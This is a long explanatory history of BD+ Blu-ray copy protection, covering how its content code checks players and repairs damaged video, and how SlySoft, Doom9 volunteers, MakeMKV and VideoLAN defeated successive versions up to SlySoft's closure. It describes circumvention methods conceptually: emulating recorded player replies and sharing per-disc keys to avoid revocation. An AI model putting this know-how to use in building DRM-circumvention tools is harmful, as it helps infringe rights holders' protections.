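### Looking for signs of an imitation

A Doom9 developer quoted by Slashdot (2008) said content code is meant to detect known compromised players and known unlicensed emulators. It is limited to known ones because a studio can test only for a difference it has already found.

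Content code can read parts of a player's memory and compare them with a description of how that memory should look, which the manufacturer must give the licensing authority. The comparison may expose a software player that someone has modified. Independent Security Evaluators warned manufacturers to carefully implement the trap that allows these reads, because a mistake could let content code read the device keys.

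According to *Welcome to the BD+ library*, the code on a disc performs thousands of cryptographic calculations, file reads and detailed memory checks before it accepts a player. *libbdplus* therefore has to reproduce a player's keys, the contents of its memory and its replies about itself.

The specification also deliberately leaves some details open so that player models differ in ways a studio can test. Each manufacturer can define what one instruction does. Models may also differ in the value of one register, what they return when code reads undefined memory, and how long operations take. An emulator that follows the specification perfectly can still get these details wrong.

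Content code cannot inspect the player directly, so all of these checks rely on information that the player supplies. An emulator can return memory copied from a genuine player, as long as its author has copied the part that the code requests. The studio can choose a new check for each disc, but once the disc is on sale, the emulator's author can see the check and take unlimited time to find the correct response on a real player.

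Kocher and colleagues accepted that content code could not verify much of the information it received. They expected manufacturers to report truthfully because studios could block the products of any that lied. This argument applies to companies that need a licence and sell players to the public, but it gives no reason to trust ripping software.

### Repairing the film

During mastering, when the disc is prepared for pressing, the studio overwrites short stretches of the film with random data and hides the original bytes in the content code. The player replaces the overwritten stretches with the correct data during playback. Takashima, Muramatsu and colleagues call these stretches "broken data" in a 2011 patent assigned to Sony, *Information processing apparatus, information recording medium manufacturing apparatus, information recording medium, method*.

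If the player passes the checks, the content code gives it a conversion table. According to *Welcome to the BD+ library*, the table is usually about 1 to 2 MB long. It lists positions in the video file, with 12 bytes of replacement data for each.

Based on these figures, the table has room for roughly 50,000 to 125,000 repairs if the position and other details take up 4 to 8 bytes per entry. In a two-hour film, that would be between 7 and 17 per second. Together they would replace at most 1.5 MB, or less than 0.01 percent of a 25-gigabyte disc. Such small errors can ruin the picture because most frames in compressed video store only the changes from other frames, so an error in one can spread to the frames that depend on it.

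The studio divides the table into segments and masks each one with XOR, the operation used in the instruction filter. (This masking hides data, unlike address masking, which keeps the code inside its memory.) During playback, the player has to get the value that unmasks each segment from the content code.

Suppose a film has four damaged bytes, starting at position 5,000. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, and the player applies XOR to its binary digits.

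| Stage | Four bytes |
|---|---|
| Original film | 18, 52, 7, 201 |
| Random data on the disc at position 5,000 | 140, 9, 233, 66 |
| Masked replacement in the conversion table | 95, 182, 30, 207 |
| Value from the content code for this segment | 77, 130, 25, 6 |
| Replacement after XOR with that value | 18, 52, 7, 201 |

When playback reaches this part of the film, the player first removes the AACS encryption, which leaves the random bytes 140, 9, 233 and 66. It looks up position 5,000 in the table and combines the masked replacement with the value from the content code. It then writes the result over the random bytes and sends the repaired video to the decoder.

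A ripper that has only the AACS title key would therefore save the film with the random bytes in place. It could not recover the original bytes, because random data contains no trace of what it replaced. Because the table is masked, a ripper also cannot just take it and stop running the content code. It needs the value for every segment, and the studio can attach further checks to each request.

The repair is weak because it produces the same film every time, apart from any forensic marks. Someone who has obtained a complete, unmasked table for a disc can repair every copy of that disc without running the content code again. A table of 1 or 2 MB is much larger than a 16-byte title key but still easy to share, though it works for only one film.

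### Forensic marks in the repairs

The conversion table gives studios a convenient way to add forensic marks. In a related Sony patent application, Takashima lists three jobs for content code: checking security, converting the video, and embedding information about the player. Takashima also proposes encrypting parts of the content code with keys from a tree like the one in AACS, so that each part runs only on the intended player models or versions.

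A mark has two correct sets of bytes, unlike an ordinary repair, which has one. The player's identity determines which set is used, as in the 2003 proposal. One way to do this is to leave one version on the disc and put the other in the table, with a reference to one bit of the player's identification number. The player makes the replacement only if that bit is 1.

For example, suppose a player's number ends in 1011 and a film has four marks for those digits. The player replaces the bytes at the first, third and fourth marks and leaves the second alone, and the viewer notices nothing. If the film turns up online, the studio can check which version appears at each mark and read off 1011. With enough marks, it can recover the whole number, subject to the limits on tracing that critics of SPDC raised in 2003.

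Discs have apparently used such marks. *About BD+ and SVQ files*, an explanation by the makers of the ripping program MakeMKV, states that the repairs add marks that describe the player's virtual machine and in some cases identify the player down to its serial number. MakeMKV's makers have good reason to study this closely, but they do not name any discs or explain how often the marks identify a player's serial number.

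This kind of mark also depends on what the player reports about itself. If thousands of customers use a ripper with the same stolen identity, the marks in all their copies lead to the one player whose identity was stolen.

### What the design allowed and what discs have used

BD+ gave studios more powers than discs are known to have used. The table compares the two.

| Feature | What the design allowed | Evidence from discs |
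|---|---|---|
| Damaged video | Any change to the video that the player can reverse | AnandTech calls this one of the most common uses of BD+ |
| Player checks | Tests of keys, memory, timing and connected equipment | The *libbdplus* documentation reports thousands of calculations and checks, including detailed memory checks |
| Slots | Lists of cloned discs, viewing records, data shared between titles | *libbdplus* supports slots, but its documentation does not explain what discs store in them |
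| Forensic marks | Any information available to the content code | MakeMKV reports marks, including serial numbers in some cases |
| Messages and lower picture quality | Warnings, altered menus, or a poorer picture on suspect players | Neither *libbdplus* nor MakeMKV gives an example |
| Native code | Repairing a player's software, or disabling a malicious player | Neither *libbdplus* nor MakeMKV gives an example |

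The evidence is strongest for the damaged video and the player checks, because nobody can play or copy the affected discs without dealing with them. Other features could go unnoticed. For example, if a disc contained a software repair for one player model, people testing the disc on another model might never see that code run.

Native code was the most powerful feature on the list. It runs directly on the player's processor, outside the virtual machine, so it can correct faults that ordinary content code cannot reach. A manufacturer that discovered a security hole could write and sign a repair, and studios could distribute it on their next discs. In the design by Kocher and colleagues, the player verifies the signature before running the code, and can then apply the repair for one disc only or store it permanently. Delivery by disc would have been useful for players without an internet connection,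 which had few other ways to receive a repair.

Native code could also help expose emulators. A program written for one model's processor may depend on undocumented features or exact timing that an emulator does not reproduce. The program's result can be part of a decryption key, so the film remains damaged unless the code has actually run.

### The risk to owners

A BD+ player lets every studio run programs on it, and its owner cannot inspect them first. Kocher and colleagues expected that some content might be badly written or malicious, such as a disc that tries to extract a player's keys. They therefore used a sandbox, which limits a program to its own memory and a fixed set of permitted functions. Address masking keeps the program within that memory.

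MakeMKV's developers dispute that BD+ has a sandbox at all. They argue that content code can by design access all of the player's hardware, through native code, direct memory access, and communication with the Java programs that run on many discs. They say a disc could technically search the shared files on every computer in the owner's home network and send a report to a remote server, though they think it very unlikely that a studio would release such a disc.

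The two accounts describe different parts of the system. Masking confines the ordinary instructions, but the traps are meant to let content code reach beyond the virtual machine, so the owner's safety depends on what each trap allows. Independent Security Evaluators thought that most traps needed no special trust, because an outside program without device keys could also perform them. They expected security errors mainly in the parts that the specification left to each manufacturer. Those parts also help a studio tell one model from another, so leaving them to manufacturers makes emulation harder but also makes mistakes in real players more likely.

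Signatures on native code protect owners from unknown attackers, who cannot get a program signed, but not from the companies that sign the code. The patent mentions native code that disables malicious players by overwriting their keys, and an error in such a program could disable an honest customer's player. Owners also don't get to decide whether a signed change is good for them. A repair that closes a security hole may remove a feature they use, such as the ability to ignore regional locks.

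Slots could contain viewing records or details that identify the user, and a malicious disc might send them over the internet. Kocher and colleagues therefore suggested in the patent that manufacturers could make players stop a disc from reading slots while it has network access. Owners have no easy way to find out whether a particular player does this.

There is evidence from Blu-ray's separate Java system, though not from BD+, that code on a disc can escape a sandbox in practice. NCC Group's *Abusing Blu-ray Players Part 1* describes how a disc could get around the restrictions in PowerDVD, a widely used software player, by calling extra functions that the player's maker had left accessible to programs on the disc.

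## First breaks and new versions, 2007 to 2010

The first films with BD+ went on sale in October 2007, according to HITB's *BD+ Copy Protection Cracked* (2008). They came from Twentieth Century Fox and included *Live Free or Die Hard*, *Sunshine* and *The Hills Have Eyes*. For most of the next two years, the main opponent of BD+ was SlySoft, a small company in Antigua that sold AnyDVD HD.

SlySoft recorded its progress in release notes, which VideoHelp collects in *Complete Version history / Release notes / Changelog / What's New for AnyDVD HD*. Because the notes are the seller's own claims, they are better evidence of when SlySoft released an update to handle new content code than of how well the update worked.

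### A missing check

At the end of October 2007, SlySoft's AnyDVD HD could only warn users that a disc had BD+. CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection* quotes James Wong, SlySoft's head of development, as saying that the company had already found a way to crack BD+ and was fine-tuning it. On 7 November, Engadget's *SlySoft's latest AnyDVD beta cracks BD+* (2007) reported that a test version could copy BD+ discs.

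SlySoft announced that the program worked with every BD+ title on sale, but users on its forum had trouble copying most of them. Observers also overestimated what SlySoft had done. Bangeman (2007), in *Blu-ray's DRM crown jewel tarnished with crack of BD+*, concluded that the company had reverse-engineered the virtual machine. BetaNews, in *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?*, guessed that AnyDVD HD somehow replaced the virtual machine.

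The content code on the first discs did not check whether AACS was still present, so AnyDVD HD could remove AACS and copy everything else, including the damaged video and the content code. When someone opened the copy in PowerDVD, the player ran the content code, passed its checks and repaired the film as it would have with the original disc, so SlySoft did not have to imitate a player.

Because BD+ was still on the copy, nobody could convert the film to another format or edit it. SlySoft named one PowerDVD build that worked, 3104, and on 15 November added a workaround for build 3319, tested only with 3319a. Later accounts mention only 3319a. SlySoft also passed on reports that burned copies played on the PlayStation 3 and standalone players, but the later accounts contradict this. BetaNews' *SlySoft's AnyDVD cracks BD+...again* later called the November claim technically untrue, because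 people could play copies under certain conditions but SlySoft had not broken the protection.

Studios closed this hole by adding the missing check to the content code on later discs, which required no player updates. The Blu-ray Disc Association had described a more formal procedure in June 2006, in a document that BetaNews quotes. A studio that suspected a break would begin a "hack study", and once the maker of the suspected player had confirmed the problem, the studio could release content code that detected the break and responded to it. This procedure assumes that a player is at fault and that its maker can confirm the problem, but in November 2007 the fault was in the content code itself.

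### Fox's reply and the sale to Macrovision

On 9 January 2008, Fox maintained that nobody had compromised BD+. When a reporter asked how high-definition copies of Fox films had appeared online, a representative replied that the same titles were available on HD DVD in Europe.

This answer was reasonable but incomplete. SlySoft had not yet released anything that removed BD+, and HD DVDs had only AACS, which attackers had broken a year earlier. But people who download a film don't care which kind of disc it came from. However well the content code worked, BD+ could do little to protect a film that was sold without it in another country.

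Macrovision bought BD+ for $45 million later in November 2007, despite SlySoft's announcement. According to TechPowerUp, the deal covered the patents, the technology and the existing BD+ agreements. The price was well below the $75 million in disc fees that Kocher's firm had once hoped for. Macrovision already sold copy protection for DVDs, and it now also had to produce new content code whenever SlySoft defeated the existing code.

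### Removing BD+ completely, March 2008

On 19 March 2008, SlySoft released AnyDVD HD 6.4.0.0, the first public program that removed BD+ itself. It repaired the film during copying, so the copy no longer needed the content code or a licensed player. People could watch the copy with any suitable software, convert it or burn it to a disc. In the release notes, SlySoft described this as an improvement in "compatibility with titles released by Twentieth Century Fox".

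SlySoft could apparently have done this earlier. In TechNewsWorld's *Pirates of the Caribbean?* (2008), Peer van Heuen, its head of high-definition technologies, said that the company had intended to release the program in December but had decided "for strategic reasons" to wait for the outcome of the format war, which ended when Toshiba gave up on HD DVD in February. If van Heuen was right, SlySoft defeated the first content code in about two months but released the program after five.

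Nobody outside the company could check this, and SlySoft had a motive to present a late release as deliberate because it had promised full support by the end of 2007. But it did support HD DVD in the format war, and had used its November release notes to urge people to buy HD DVD and to ask Fox to publish its films in that format. Van Heuen did not explain how waiting would help.

He admitted that the discs released so far had not used everything BD+ could do, and he expected later ones to have more polished protection. In the worst case, he joked, the boss would lock the developers in the company dungeon with bread and water for three months until they succeeded again.

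The first problems appeared the same day. Bender (2008), in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes*, reported that copies of *Robocop* had picture errors, *Sunshine* was still region-locked, and AnyDVD HD could not copy *Hitman*, a new Fox title, at all. Fox had apparently begun using new content code before SlySoft released its workaround for the old code. Bender suggested that BD+ might be valuable to Fox only for the time each version took to crack, since Fox could not prevent the cracking.

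On 26 March, only a week after its first full release, SlySoft released a test version that could copy the US disc of *Hitman*. The same version corrected small glitches that had affected one or two frames per film on BD+ discs. Such glitches would be expected if the program had got a few of the thousands of repairs wrong.

### Jumper and the summer of 2008

The next new version came with *Jumper*, another Fox film, in May 2008. AnyDVD HD could not remove the protection at first, and according to some later accounts, SlySoft worked on it for several months. But SlySoft listed the US edition as supported in its release notes of 17 June, so the delay probably lasted only weeks.

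The longer estimate may come from other discs. On 25 July SlySoft added support for another "new version" of BD+, and on 22 October it added support for more. In August it fixed an error that affected discs with more than one protected title, such as the third season of *Prison Break*.

The release notes from this period also suggest that studios used BD+ on some discs to warn owners that their players' firmware, or built-in software, needed an update. In October 2008, SlySoft introduced a new method for removing what it called the "BD+ firmware warning", and in January 2009 it fixed the method for some titles. The designers had proposed such warnings in 2003 as one of the milder responses.

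### The Doom9 emulator

SlySoft kept its method secret. Bangeman explained that the company paid for its work by selling software, and that other developers could have used a published method without paying for the research. Anyone who wanted to write a free program to play or copy BD+ discs therefore had to work out a method independently.

Members of the Doom9 video forum began working to circumvent BD+ on 24 August 2008. One of the main developers, who used the name Oopho2ei, did not claim to be a professional programmer. According to Slashdot's *Doom9 Researchers Break BD+* (2008), someone from SlySoft offered a hint early in the discussion and then stopped for fear of being fired. The group produced its first correctly repaired film by late October. In early November, about ten weeks after starting, it announced that people could play discs from before May 2008 using only open-source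 software.

TechRadar's *Blu-ray copy protection crack hits net* noted that using the group's emulator still required a good understanding of programming. Using the emulator also depended on progress against AACS, because nobody can repair a film that is still encrypted. Doom9's *News Archive* (2008) noted that the discovery of new AACS keys had made the open-source work possible.

The emulator worked because content code gets all its information from the player. If an emulator returns exactly the same replies as a licensed player, the content code must behave the same way.

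Suppose a disc's content code requests four bytes from a certain part of the player's memory, and a licensed player returns 12, 200, 7 and 31. The developers can monitor a software player on their own PC and record those bytes. Their emulator then returns the same bytes when it receives the same request. The result will be correct whether the content code combines the bytes with a key, compares them with a stored value, or uses them to decode its next instructions.

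A developer quoted by Slashdot argued more generally that, as long as the group had a working licensed player, it could record what that player did and adjust the emulator until the two matched. Even if a manufacturer had mixed a secret key into a calculation so thoroughly that nobody could extract it, the emulator could reuse the whole calculation with the key still inside.

Hiding the key in this way prevents others from reading it but not from using it. The Doom9 group only had to imitate the replies that actual discs requested, so it did not need the exact imitation of a player that Independent Security Evaluators had thought extremely unlikely. For example, its emulator could not run native code, but the developers had not found a disc that used any.

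### Was BD+ permanently broken?

Slashdot readers disagreed about what the group had achieved. One argued that BD+ was now for the most part permanently broken, because the emulator could run any new program a studio wrote for the virtual machine. Another called the announcement an exaggeration and said the work was far from finished.

The second reader turned out to be right, because a new program could make a request that no earlier disc had made, and the developers would then have to find out how a real player responded.

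A third reader proposed a more drastic defence, in which studios would write content code that rejected every software player. Attackers would then have to study the chips of hardware players. This would make sense only if piracy cost a studio more than the sales it lost by excluding PC viewers. If a tenth of viewers watched Blu-ray on a PC, the studio would give up about a tenth of its customers.

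Someone else objected that an attacker could use an emulator to run the code that rejected software players, see which test the emulator failed, and change it to resemble a hardware player. This would work against a test that looks for signs of a software player and then stops, but not against one that uses a hardware player's secret as a decryption key. The proposal was therefore technically sound. Studios nevertheless continued to support software players, and SlySoft was still helping its customers use several of them in 2010.

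### The versions of November 2008

Macrovision had new content code ready at about the time the Doom9 group was celebrating. Discs released from late October and early November 2008 carried several new versions that neither SlySoft nor the volunteers could handle. SlySoft warned that a solution might take a few months. On 12 November, it added an error message to AnyDVD HD for discs whose BD+ protection it could not yet remove, and by the end of the month the program switched itself off when it detected one.

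Doom9's editor called this a temporary victory for Macrovision. BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008) reports that Macrovision apparently avoided its harshest option, disabling players, but that some people complained that discs they had bought would not play.

On 29 December, SlySoft announced that version 6.5.0.2 could decrypt "all commercial Blu-ray releases", but it issued a corrected version that afternoon and another on 30 December. It did not say that all the remaining discs should work, including the second *X-Files* film and *Meet Dave*, until 31 December. The new code had stopped AnyDVD HD for about two months, including the Christmas shopping season, compared with the three months Van Heuen had given as the worst case.

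Until the end of 2008, SlySoft sold AnyDVD HD with lifetime updates, typically for €79. From 2009, buyers had to pay for an annual subscription. Doom9's editor attributed the change to the studios, whose new protection methods kept requiring updates.

### Australia and one program per master

In February 2009, buyers of *Australia*, another Fox film, found that AnyDVD HD could not copy it. SlySoft's users counted the disc's BD+ code as the fourth version, although the company had by then listed more than four "new versions" in its release notes. The total depends on how different two programs must be to count as separate versions.

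SlySoft's response of 19 March worked for *Australia*, *The Robe* and *South Pacific*, but not for several other recent releases, including *Slumdog Millionaire*, *Marley & Me*, *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and the *X-Men* trilogy. Until then, SlySoft's response to a new BD+ version had usually worked, after a few corrections, for all the discs that used that version.

This was because every Blu-ray master now had its own program, as IamTheRealMike (2009) described in *BD+ Resealed Once Again*. A master is the original from which a factory presses discs. A film usually has several, because editions for different regions differ in language and extras, so a film with six regional masters would have six programs.

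This went further than the designers had suggested in 2003, and it avoided the risk that a single break would compromise many films. But IamTheRealMike judged the change largely ineffective.

SlySoft dealt with it through customer reports. When AnyDVD HD could not copy a disc, the buyer sent the company a log file from the program. SlySoft then added support for that master to its next update, usually within a few days, so later buyers of the same edition did not have to wait. From 25 March to 11 June 2009, SlySoft issued 19 versions whose release notes listed new or updated BD+ support, or about one every four days. Some of these entries probably repeat earlier ones, because the notes for a test version often include those for the previous one.

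The new method was weak because its programs differed from one another without being difficult in new ways. Macrovision could generate many variants with little effort, but once SlySoft knew how to solve one, it could solve the next with little effort too, by repeating much of the same work. The November 2008 versions had lasted longer because SlySoft first had to work out how to solve them.

### Why the volunteers stopped

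The Doom9 project never got beyond its programs of late 2008, which could handle discs up to about October of that year. One of them, DumpHD, could remove BD+ while it copied a disc. By July 2009, according to IamTheRealMike, the work had stalled completely and SlySoft was the only group still keeping up. He concluded that only full-time professionals working for profit could beat BD+ consistently.

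Emulation still worked in principle, but it now took more work. Someone had to study each new kind of program closely, and each new master required someone who owned the disc. SlySoft had paid staff to study the programs and thousands of customers who owned discs, while the volunteers had a forum and worked in their spare time.

The volunteers' openness may also have put them at a disadvantage. Anyone could read their emulator's source code, so Macrovision's engineers could have looked for a request that it answered wrongly. SlySoft kept its source code secret, so the engineers would have had to find its program's mistakes by experiment. There is no evidence, though, that Macrovision aimed new code at the volunteers. A Slashdot reader pointed out in November 2008 that no studio was yet searching for their emulator, and code written to stop SlySoft could also have stopped the volunteers.

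There may also have been less reason to continue. One reader of IamTheRealMike's report argued that few people yet cared about Blu-ray. DVDs had attracted many free copying programs because almost everyone owned DVDs, the reader said, and the same might happen with Blu-ray if it became as popular. Doom9's editor put Blu-ray's market share at only 14 percent in December 2008, even after *The Dark Knight*, its best-selling title, had raised it.

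Another reader replied that programmers had broken CSS in 1999, well before most people had a DVD player. Popularity alone therefore can't explain the difference. CSS had one fixed design, so a small group could break it once for everyone. A volunteer who solved one version of BD+ could expect to have to do it again within months. People who only wanted to copy their discs had little reason to help, because they could buy AnyDVD HD.

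The same reader then predicted that Blu-ray would probably never be cracked. Someone else asked how that could be right when SlySoft's customers could copy all but 19 films.

### The nineteen films of July 2009

Another new set of programs accounted for those 19 films. They appeared around the time Paramount joined Fox in licensing BD+, and on 1 July 2009 IamTheRealMike reported that nobody could decrypt them. The release notes fit this account. SlySoft had added BD+ support every few days that spring, but added none for more than three weeks after 11 June.

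SlySoft first responded on 6 July, when it announced support for "some" new BD+ protections and named the editions of *Quantum of Solace* sold in Japan and Hong Kong. It dropped the word "some" from 17 July and, after several more tests, issued a finished version on 24 July. SlySoft did not list the 19 films with a date for each, but the change of wording suggests that it solved most or all of them between 6 and 24 July, about three to six weeks after the updates had stopped.

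From 21 May, SlySoft no longer let people try test versions of AnyDVD HD free of charge, and in the summer and autumn it offered several versions only to registered customers. It did not explain why in the release notes. The restrictions gave people who wanted to copy the newest discs a reason to pay. They may also have made the program a little harder for Macrovision to obtain, though Macrovision could have bought a copy.

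On 7 October 2009, MakeMKV's developers announced support for BD+. Their program became the second that could handle every BD+ disc released by then. SlySoft's AnyDVD HD had been the only one for just a few months, after the Doom9 project stalled. A second program also made it harder for Macrovision to stop copying altogether, because new content code that exposed a mistake in AnyDVD HD would not necessarily expose one in MakeMKV.

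SlySoft still could not be certain that AnyDVD Hd removed BD+ correctly. On 2 December 2009, it added a warning for cases where the program might not have done so and some frames might be scrambled. In November 2008, the program had detected that it could not remove the protection and had switched itself off. Now it could finish a copy without confirming that every repair was correct. This was more troublesome for users, who might discover the damage only when watching the copy.

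### Avatar and the rippers of 2010

For example, separate masters of Fox's *Avatar*, a major release, had separate BD+ programs. SlySoft released its first software version for the film on 22 April 2010, then worked through the editions one region at a time.

| Date of SlySoft's version | Editions of *Avatar* added |
|---|---|
| 22 April | United States |
| 23 April | Both US versions; France, Germany, Switzerland and other European countries |
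| 26 April | United Kingdom; Poland, Italy, Spain and other European countries; Japan |
| 28 April | China, Korea and Taiwan |
| 30 April | All remaining editions except the one sold in Brazil |
| 3 May | Brazil |

A customer in Brazil had to wait 11 days longer than one in the United States. The delay inconvenienced people who wanted to copy their own discs but did little to keep the film off the internet, since file sharers needed only one good copy from any country. To stop them, Fox would have had to delay the cracking of every edition, and the extra programs could not do that once SlySoft had cracked the first edition.

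The protection also caused trouble for people who were not trying to copy discs. According to SlySoft, *Avatar* did not play in some licensed software players, including older versions of PowerDVD and two versions of an ArcSoft program, until users installed AnyDVD HD. SlySoft had an interest in saying so, since it sold AnyDVD HD, but it blamed a black screen in one build of PowerDVD 10 on a bug in that player rather than the protection.

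New BD+ programs continued to appear after *Avatar*. In June 2010 alone, SlySoft issued 12 versions of AnyDVD HD whose release notes listed new BD+ support. During 2010, other companies, including the makers of DVDFab, Pavtube and BlindWrite, also released software that could decrypt BD+ discs, so people whose usual software failed on a new film could try another product.

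## BD+ and the ripping programs from 2010 to 2026

By the end of 2010, at least five ripping programs could handle BD+. Rovi, formerly Macrovision, owned the technology and wanted to sell it along with its other security businesses to concentrate on television guides and databases about films and music. On 1 July 2011, it sold BD+ to Irdeto, a security firm owned by the South African media group Naspers.

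Irdeto agreed to pay up to $25 million in cash, depending on milestones, according to Next TV's *Irdeto Acquires Blu-ray Security Unit From Rovi*. Macrovision had paid $45 million plus warrants less than four years earlier. About 30 employees in San Francisco and Burbank came with the technology.

### Irdeto's plan

Copyright and Technology's *Irdeto Acquires BD+ Technology from Rovi* (2011) reports that a major Hollywood studio brokered Rovi's sale of BD+ to Irdeto in the hope that Irdeto could repair Blu-ray's security. Irdeto did not name the studio. Two Irdeto executives considered the existing approach "static" and broken, according to VideoNuze's *Irdeto Bolsters Blu-ray Security With BD+ Acquisition from Rovi*.

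Irdeto announced that it would combine BD+ with ActiveCloak, its system for protecting online video. The company would watch for attacks for as long as a disc was earning money, and would change the security for each film. It also planned to use Cloakware, a technology that disguises software to make it harder for attackers to read or alter. Irdeto told Copyright and Technology that this was a difficult engineering problem but one it expected to solve within a few months.

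BD+ discs had already used a separate program for each master since 2009, and SlySoft had usually needed only a few days to solve each one. Irdeto therefore had to make each program harder to solve, even for someone who had solved the previous one. Cloakware was the part of its plan that might have achieved this.

The goal was much the same as in 2003. Jan Steenkamp, an Irdeto vice president, told Next TV that the company wanted discs to spend longer on the shelf before pirates copied them and that pirates would never give up.

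Copyright and Technology doubted that anyone would pay for better protection, although the designers of BD+ had expected studios to buy as much as each film deserved. Player manufacturers were unlikely to accept higher licence fees for an improved BD+. Irdeto said it would get "something" if the repair succeeded but would not say what, and the article suspected that the reward would mostly be prestige. If so, Irdeto had a good reason to fix Blu-ray once but less reason to keep fixing it for years.

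### Generations 10 to 14

New versions of BD+ kept appearing before the sale. In PR Newswire's *Passkey First to Support 10th Generation BD+ to Help Users Enjoy Blu-ray* (2011), the makers of DVDFab announced on 14 April that their program Passkey could remove the tenth generation, and that no other software could yet do so. This was an advertisement, so the claim to be first deserves some caution.

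The highest publicly documented generation appears to be 14. A user of VideoLAN's code-sharing site reported that a test tool had found this number on a disc of *Prometheus*, a 2012 Fox film. The Passkey announcement came before Irdeto bought BD+ and *Prometheus* came after, so Irdeto probably developed some of the four generations in between.

SlySoft's users had counted the code on *Australia* as the fourth version in February 2009. If all three counts used the same numbering, BD+ went through about ten generations in under four years. But the counts come from different people, and a higher number doesn't measure how much harder the new code was to solve.

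### Solving each disc once

According to the Passkey announcement, DVDFab's makers added support for the new generation by updating their server, so customers did not have to install a new version of the program. Other rippers also came to rely on online services, which changed what an attacker had to do.

The Doom9 emulator of 2008 had to imitate a player entirely on the user's PC. A program like this has to contain a player's keys or get them from the user. Rovi or Irdeto could obtain a copy, find out which player's keys it used, and reject that player on later discs.

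MakeMKV avoids this by keeping the keys separate from the program. The program contains a virtual machine that can run the content code of any BD+ disc, but it contains no BD+ keys. The keys come in two kinds of small file, typically less than 64 bytes.

| | Generic file | Disc-specific file |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | All BD+ discs released before a certain date | One disc |
| After publication | Fails on newer discs once the authority revokes its keys | Works indefinitely |
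| What the authority can learn | Which keys to revoke | Nothing that helps with revocation, according to MakeMKV |

The two kinds of file resemble device keys and title keys in AACS, where a careful attacker also publishes only the less revealing kind.

When a user inserts a disc that MakeMKV cannot yet handle, the program can save a dump file with the information its developers need from that disc. The user sends the dump to the developers, who produce a file for that disc and put it on their server. Since version 1.5.8, MakeMKV has downloaded these disc-specific files automatically, so the next person with the same disc may not notice that it has BD+.

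The method works because the content code on a pressed disc cannot change. It will run the same checks in ten years as it does today, so a correct solution for that disc will still work even if the studio puts better code on later discs.

SlySoft had also relied on customers' reports since 2009, but it delivered the results in new versions of AnyDVD HD, sometimes every few days. By 2016, AnyDVD HD used an online database as well.

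### What sharing did to the attackers' costs

If ripper companies share their solutions with all their customers, the amount of work they have to do is roughly:

total work = (number of generations × work to understand one) + (number of masters × work to solve one)

The developers' total work does not depend on how many people copy discs. Suppose a new generation takes 40 hours to understand, studios use it on 60 masters, and each master then takes one hour. The developers spend 100 hours in total, which is one hour per customer if they have 100 customers and 3.6 seconds if they have 100,000.

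A studio can still increase the developers' total work by introducing new generations more often, making each master harder to solve, or producing more masters. The first two methods also delay the earliest copy of a film. Extra masters do much less against file sharing, as the regional editions of *Avatar* had shown. If the studio in the example doubled its masters to 120, the developers would need 160 hours, but they could solve the first edition as quickly as before.

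Sharing does not help the first person to try a disc, who has to send in a dump and wait. A rare edition may go unsolved for a long time if nobody who owns it reports it. The system also depends on the developers continuing to do the work and the server staying online. If the company closes, customers whose program needs the server can lose support for new discs.

### An open-source library without keys

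Volunteers tried again to tackle BD+ in December 2013, when VideoLAN released *libbdplus*. The group's president announced it on Christmas Eve. In *The state of the open Blu-Ray playback in 2013*, Kempf (2013) described it as a library for research into BD+ that contained no keys or configuration files, and warned that it was at an early stage. To play a BD+ disc with open-source software, people had to find suitable configuration files elsewhere. Kempf acknowledged that it was simpler to use MakeMKV or AnyDVD HD with VLC, VideoLAN's media player.

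In *Bluray*, a feature request on VideoLAN's forum, candela (2017) explained that the library could generate a conversion table (the list of repairs for a film's damaged video) only for the first few versions of BD+. The user asked for a way to load an existing table. Ten months later Kempf replied "Patches welcome", meaning that anyone who wanted the feature could write it.

Volunteers did so in October 2021, according to VideoLAN's record of changes to the library. With a saved table, the library can repair the film without generating a table itself. MakeMKV's disc-specific files use the same idea, but a full table is over 1 MB, while MakeMKV's file takes only a few dozen bytes because MakeMKV still runs the content code.

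The volunteers also worked on a more compact method that saves only the masks, which are the values from the content code that unlock each segment of the conversion table. With these masks, the library can apply the repairs as the film plays, without a full table. All the masks for a disc take less than 10 KB.

But the library's developers distinguish two modes of operation, and noted that the second seemed to use different masks. These masks might also change between players or playback sessions, though the developers put a question mark after this point.

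If they were right, people could not simply share the masks. For example, if a damaged byte should be 18, the player might receive the masked value 95 and the mask 77 in one session, which give 18 when combined with XOR. In another session, it might receive 12 and the mask 30, which also give 18. Someone who saved the mask 77 from the first session and applied it to the 12 from the second would get 65, and the picture would stay damaged.

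Someone who saved the finished repair would not have this problem, because the correct byte is 18 in both sessions. Changing the masks therefore stops people from sharing the masks, but not from sharing the complete table or the repaired film. To prevent that, the studio would have to make the correct film different for each player. Forensic marks do this in a few places, but only to help identify the player, and any version of a mark gives a watchable picture.

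VideoLAN still describes the library as a research project, and its latest release is version 0.2.0.

### The case against SlySoft

Companies that sold rippers had offices, bank accounts and websites, so rights holders could also take them to court. AACS LA, which licenses AACS, took most of this legal action. It first referred SlySoft to the authorities in Antigua in 2007, according to TorrentFreak's *Hollywood Escalates DVD Ripping Case to International Incident* (2016), and an attempt to take the company to court in 2011 failed.

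Antigua's 2003 law against circumventing copy protection allowed criminal prosecution but not private lawsuits, so AACS LA had to persuade the authorities to prosecute. On 21 February 2014, a court in St. John's found SlySoft's owner, Giancarlo Bettini, guilty on six charges and fined him $5,000 for each. AACS LA's lawyer, Bruce Turnbull, told Tribbey in *AACS LA Marks Legal Victory vs. SlySoft* that Antigua had never enforced this part of the law before. He cared less about the $30,000 in fines than about having a verdict to show companies that did business with SlySoft.

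CIO's *Blu-ray cracking software makers are giving up* puts the fine at $11,000. The larger figure of 30,000 was probably in East Caribbean dollars, Antigua's currency, because that amount is worth about 11,000 US dollars.

Bettini appealed, which suspended the conviction, and SlySoft kept selling AnyDVD HD for two more years. In February 2016, AACS LA asked the US Trade Representative to put Antigua on a list of countries with serious copyright problems. Later that month SlySoft closed, citing "recent regulatory requirements". TorrentFreak wrote in *Popular Blu-Ray Ripping Software Shuts Down Following Legal Pressure* that AACS LA's request had probably played a significant part, but it could not confirm this.

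Irdeto may have contributed too. A SlySoft employee called Tom wrote on the company's forum that it had been under legal pressure from several sides. Digital Digest's *Popular Blu-ray Ripping Tools Calls It Quits* quotes a list that includes Irdeto, the US Department of Justice and AACS LA. It is unclear from Tom's remark whether Irdeto's complaint was about BD+.

### RedFox

SlySoft's developers were not based in Antigua and still had access to the systems needed to build the software. In early March 2016, about a week after the closure, they released a new version of AnyDVD under the name RedFox, with a website registered in Belize. The new version connected to a new online database, which existing customers needed for some discs.

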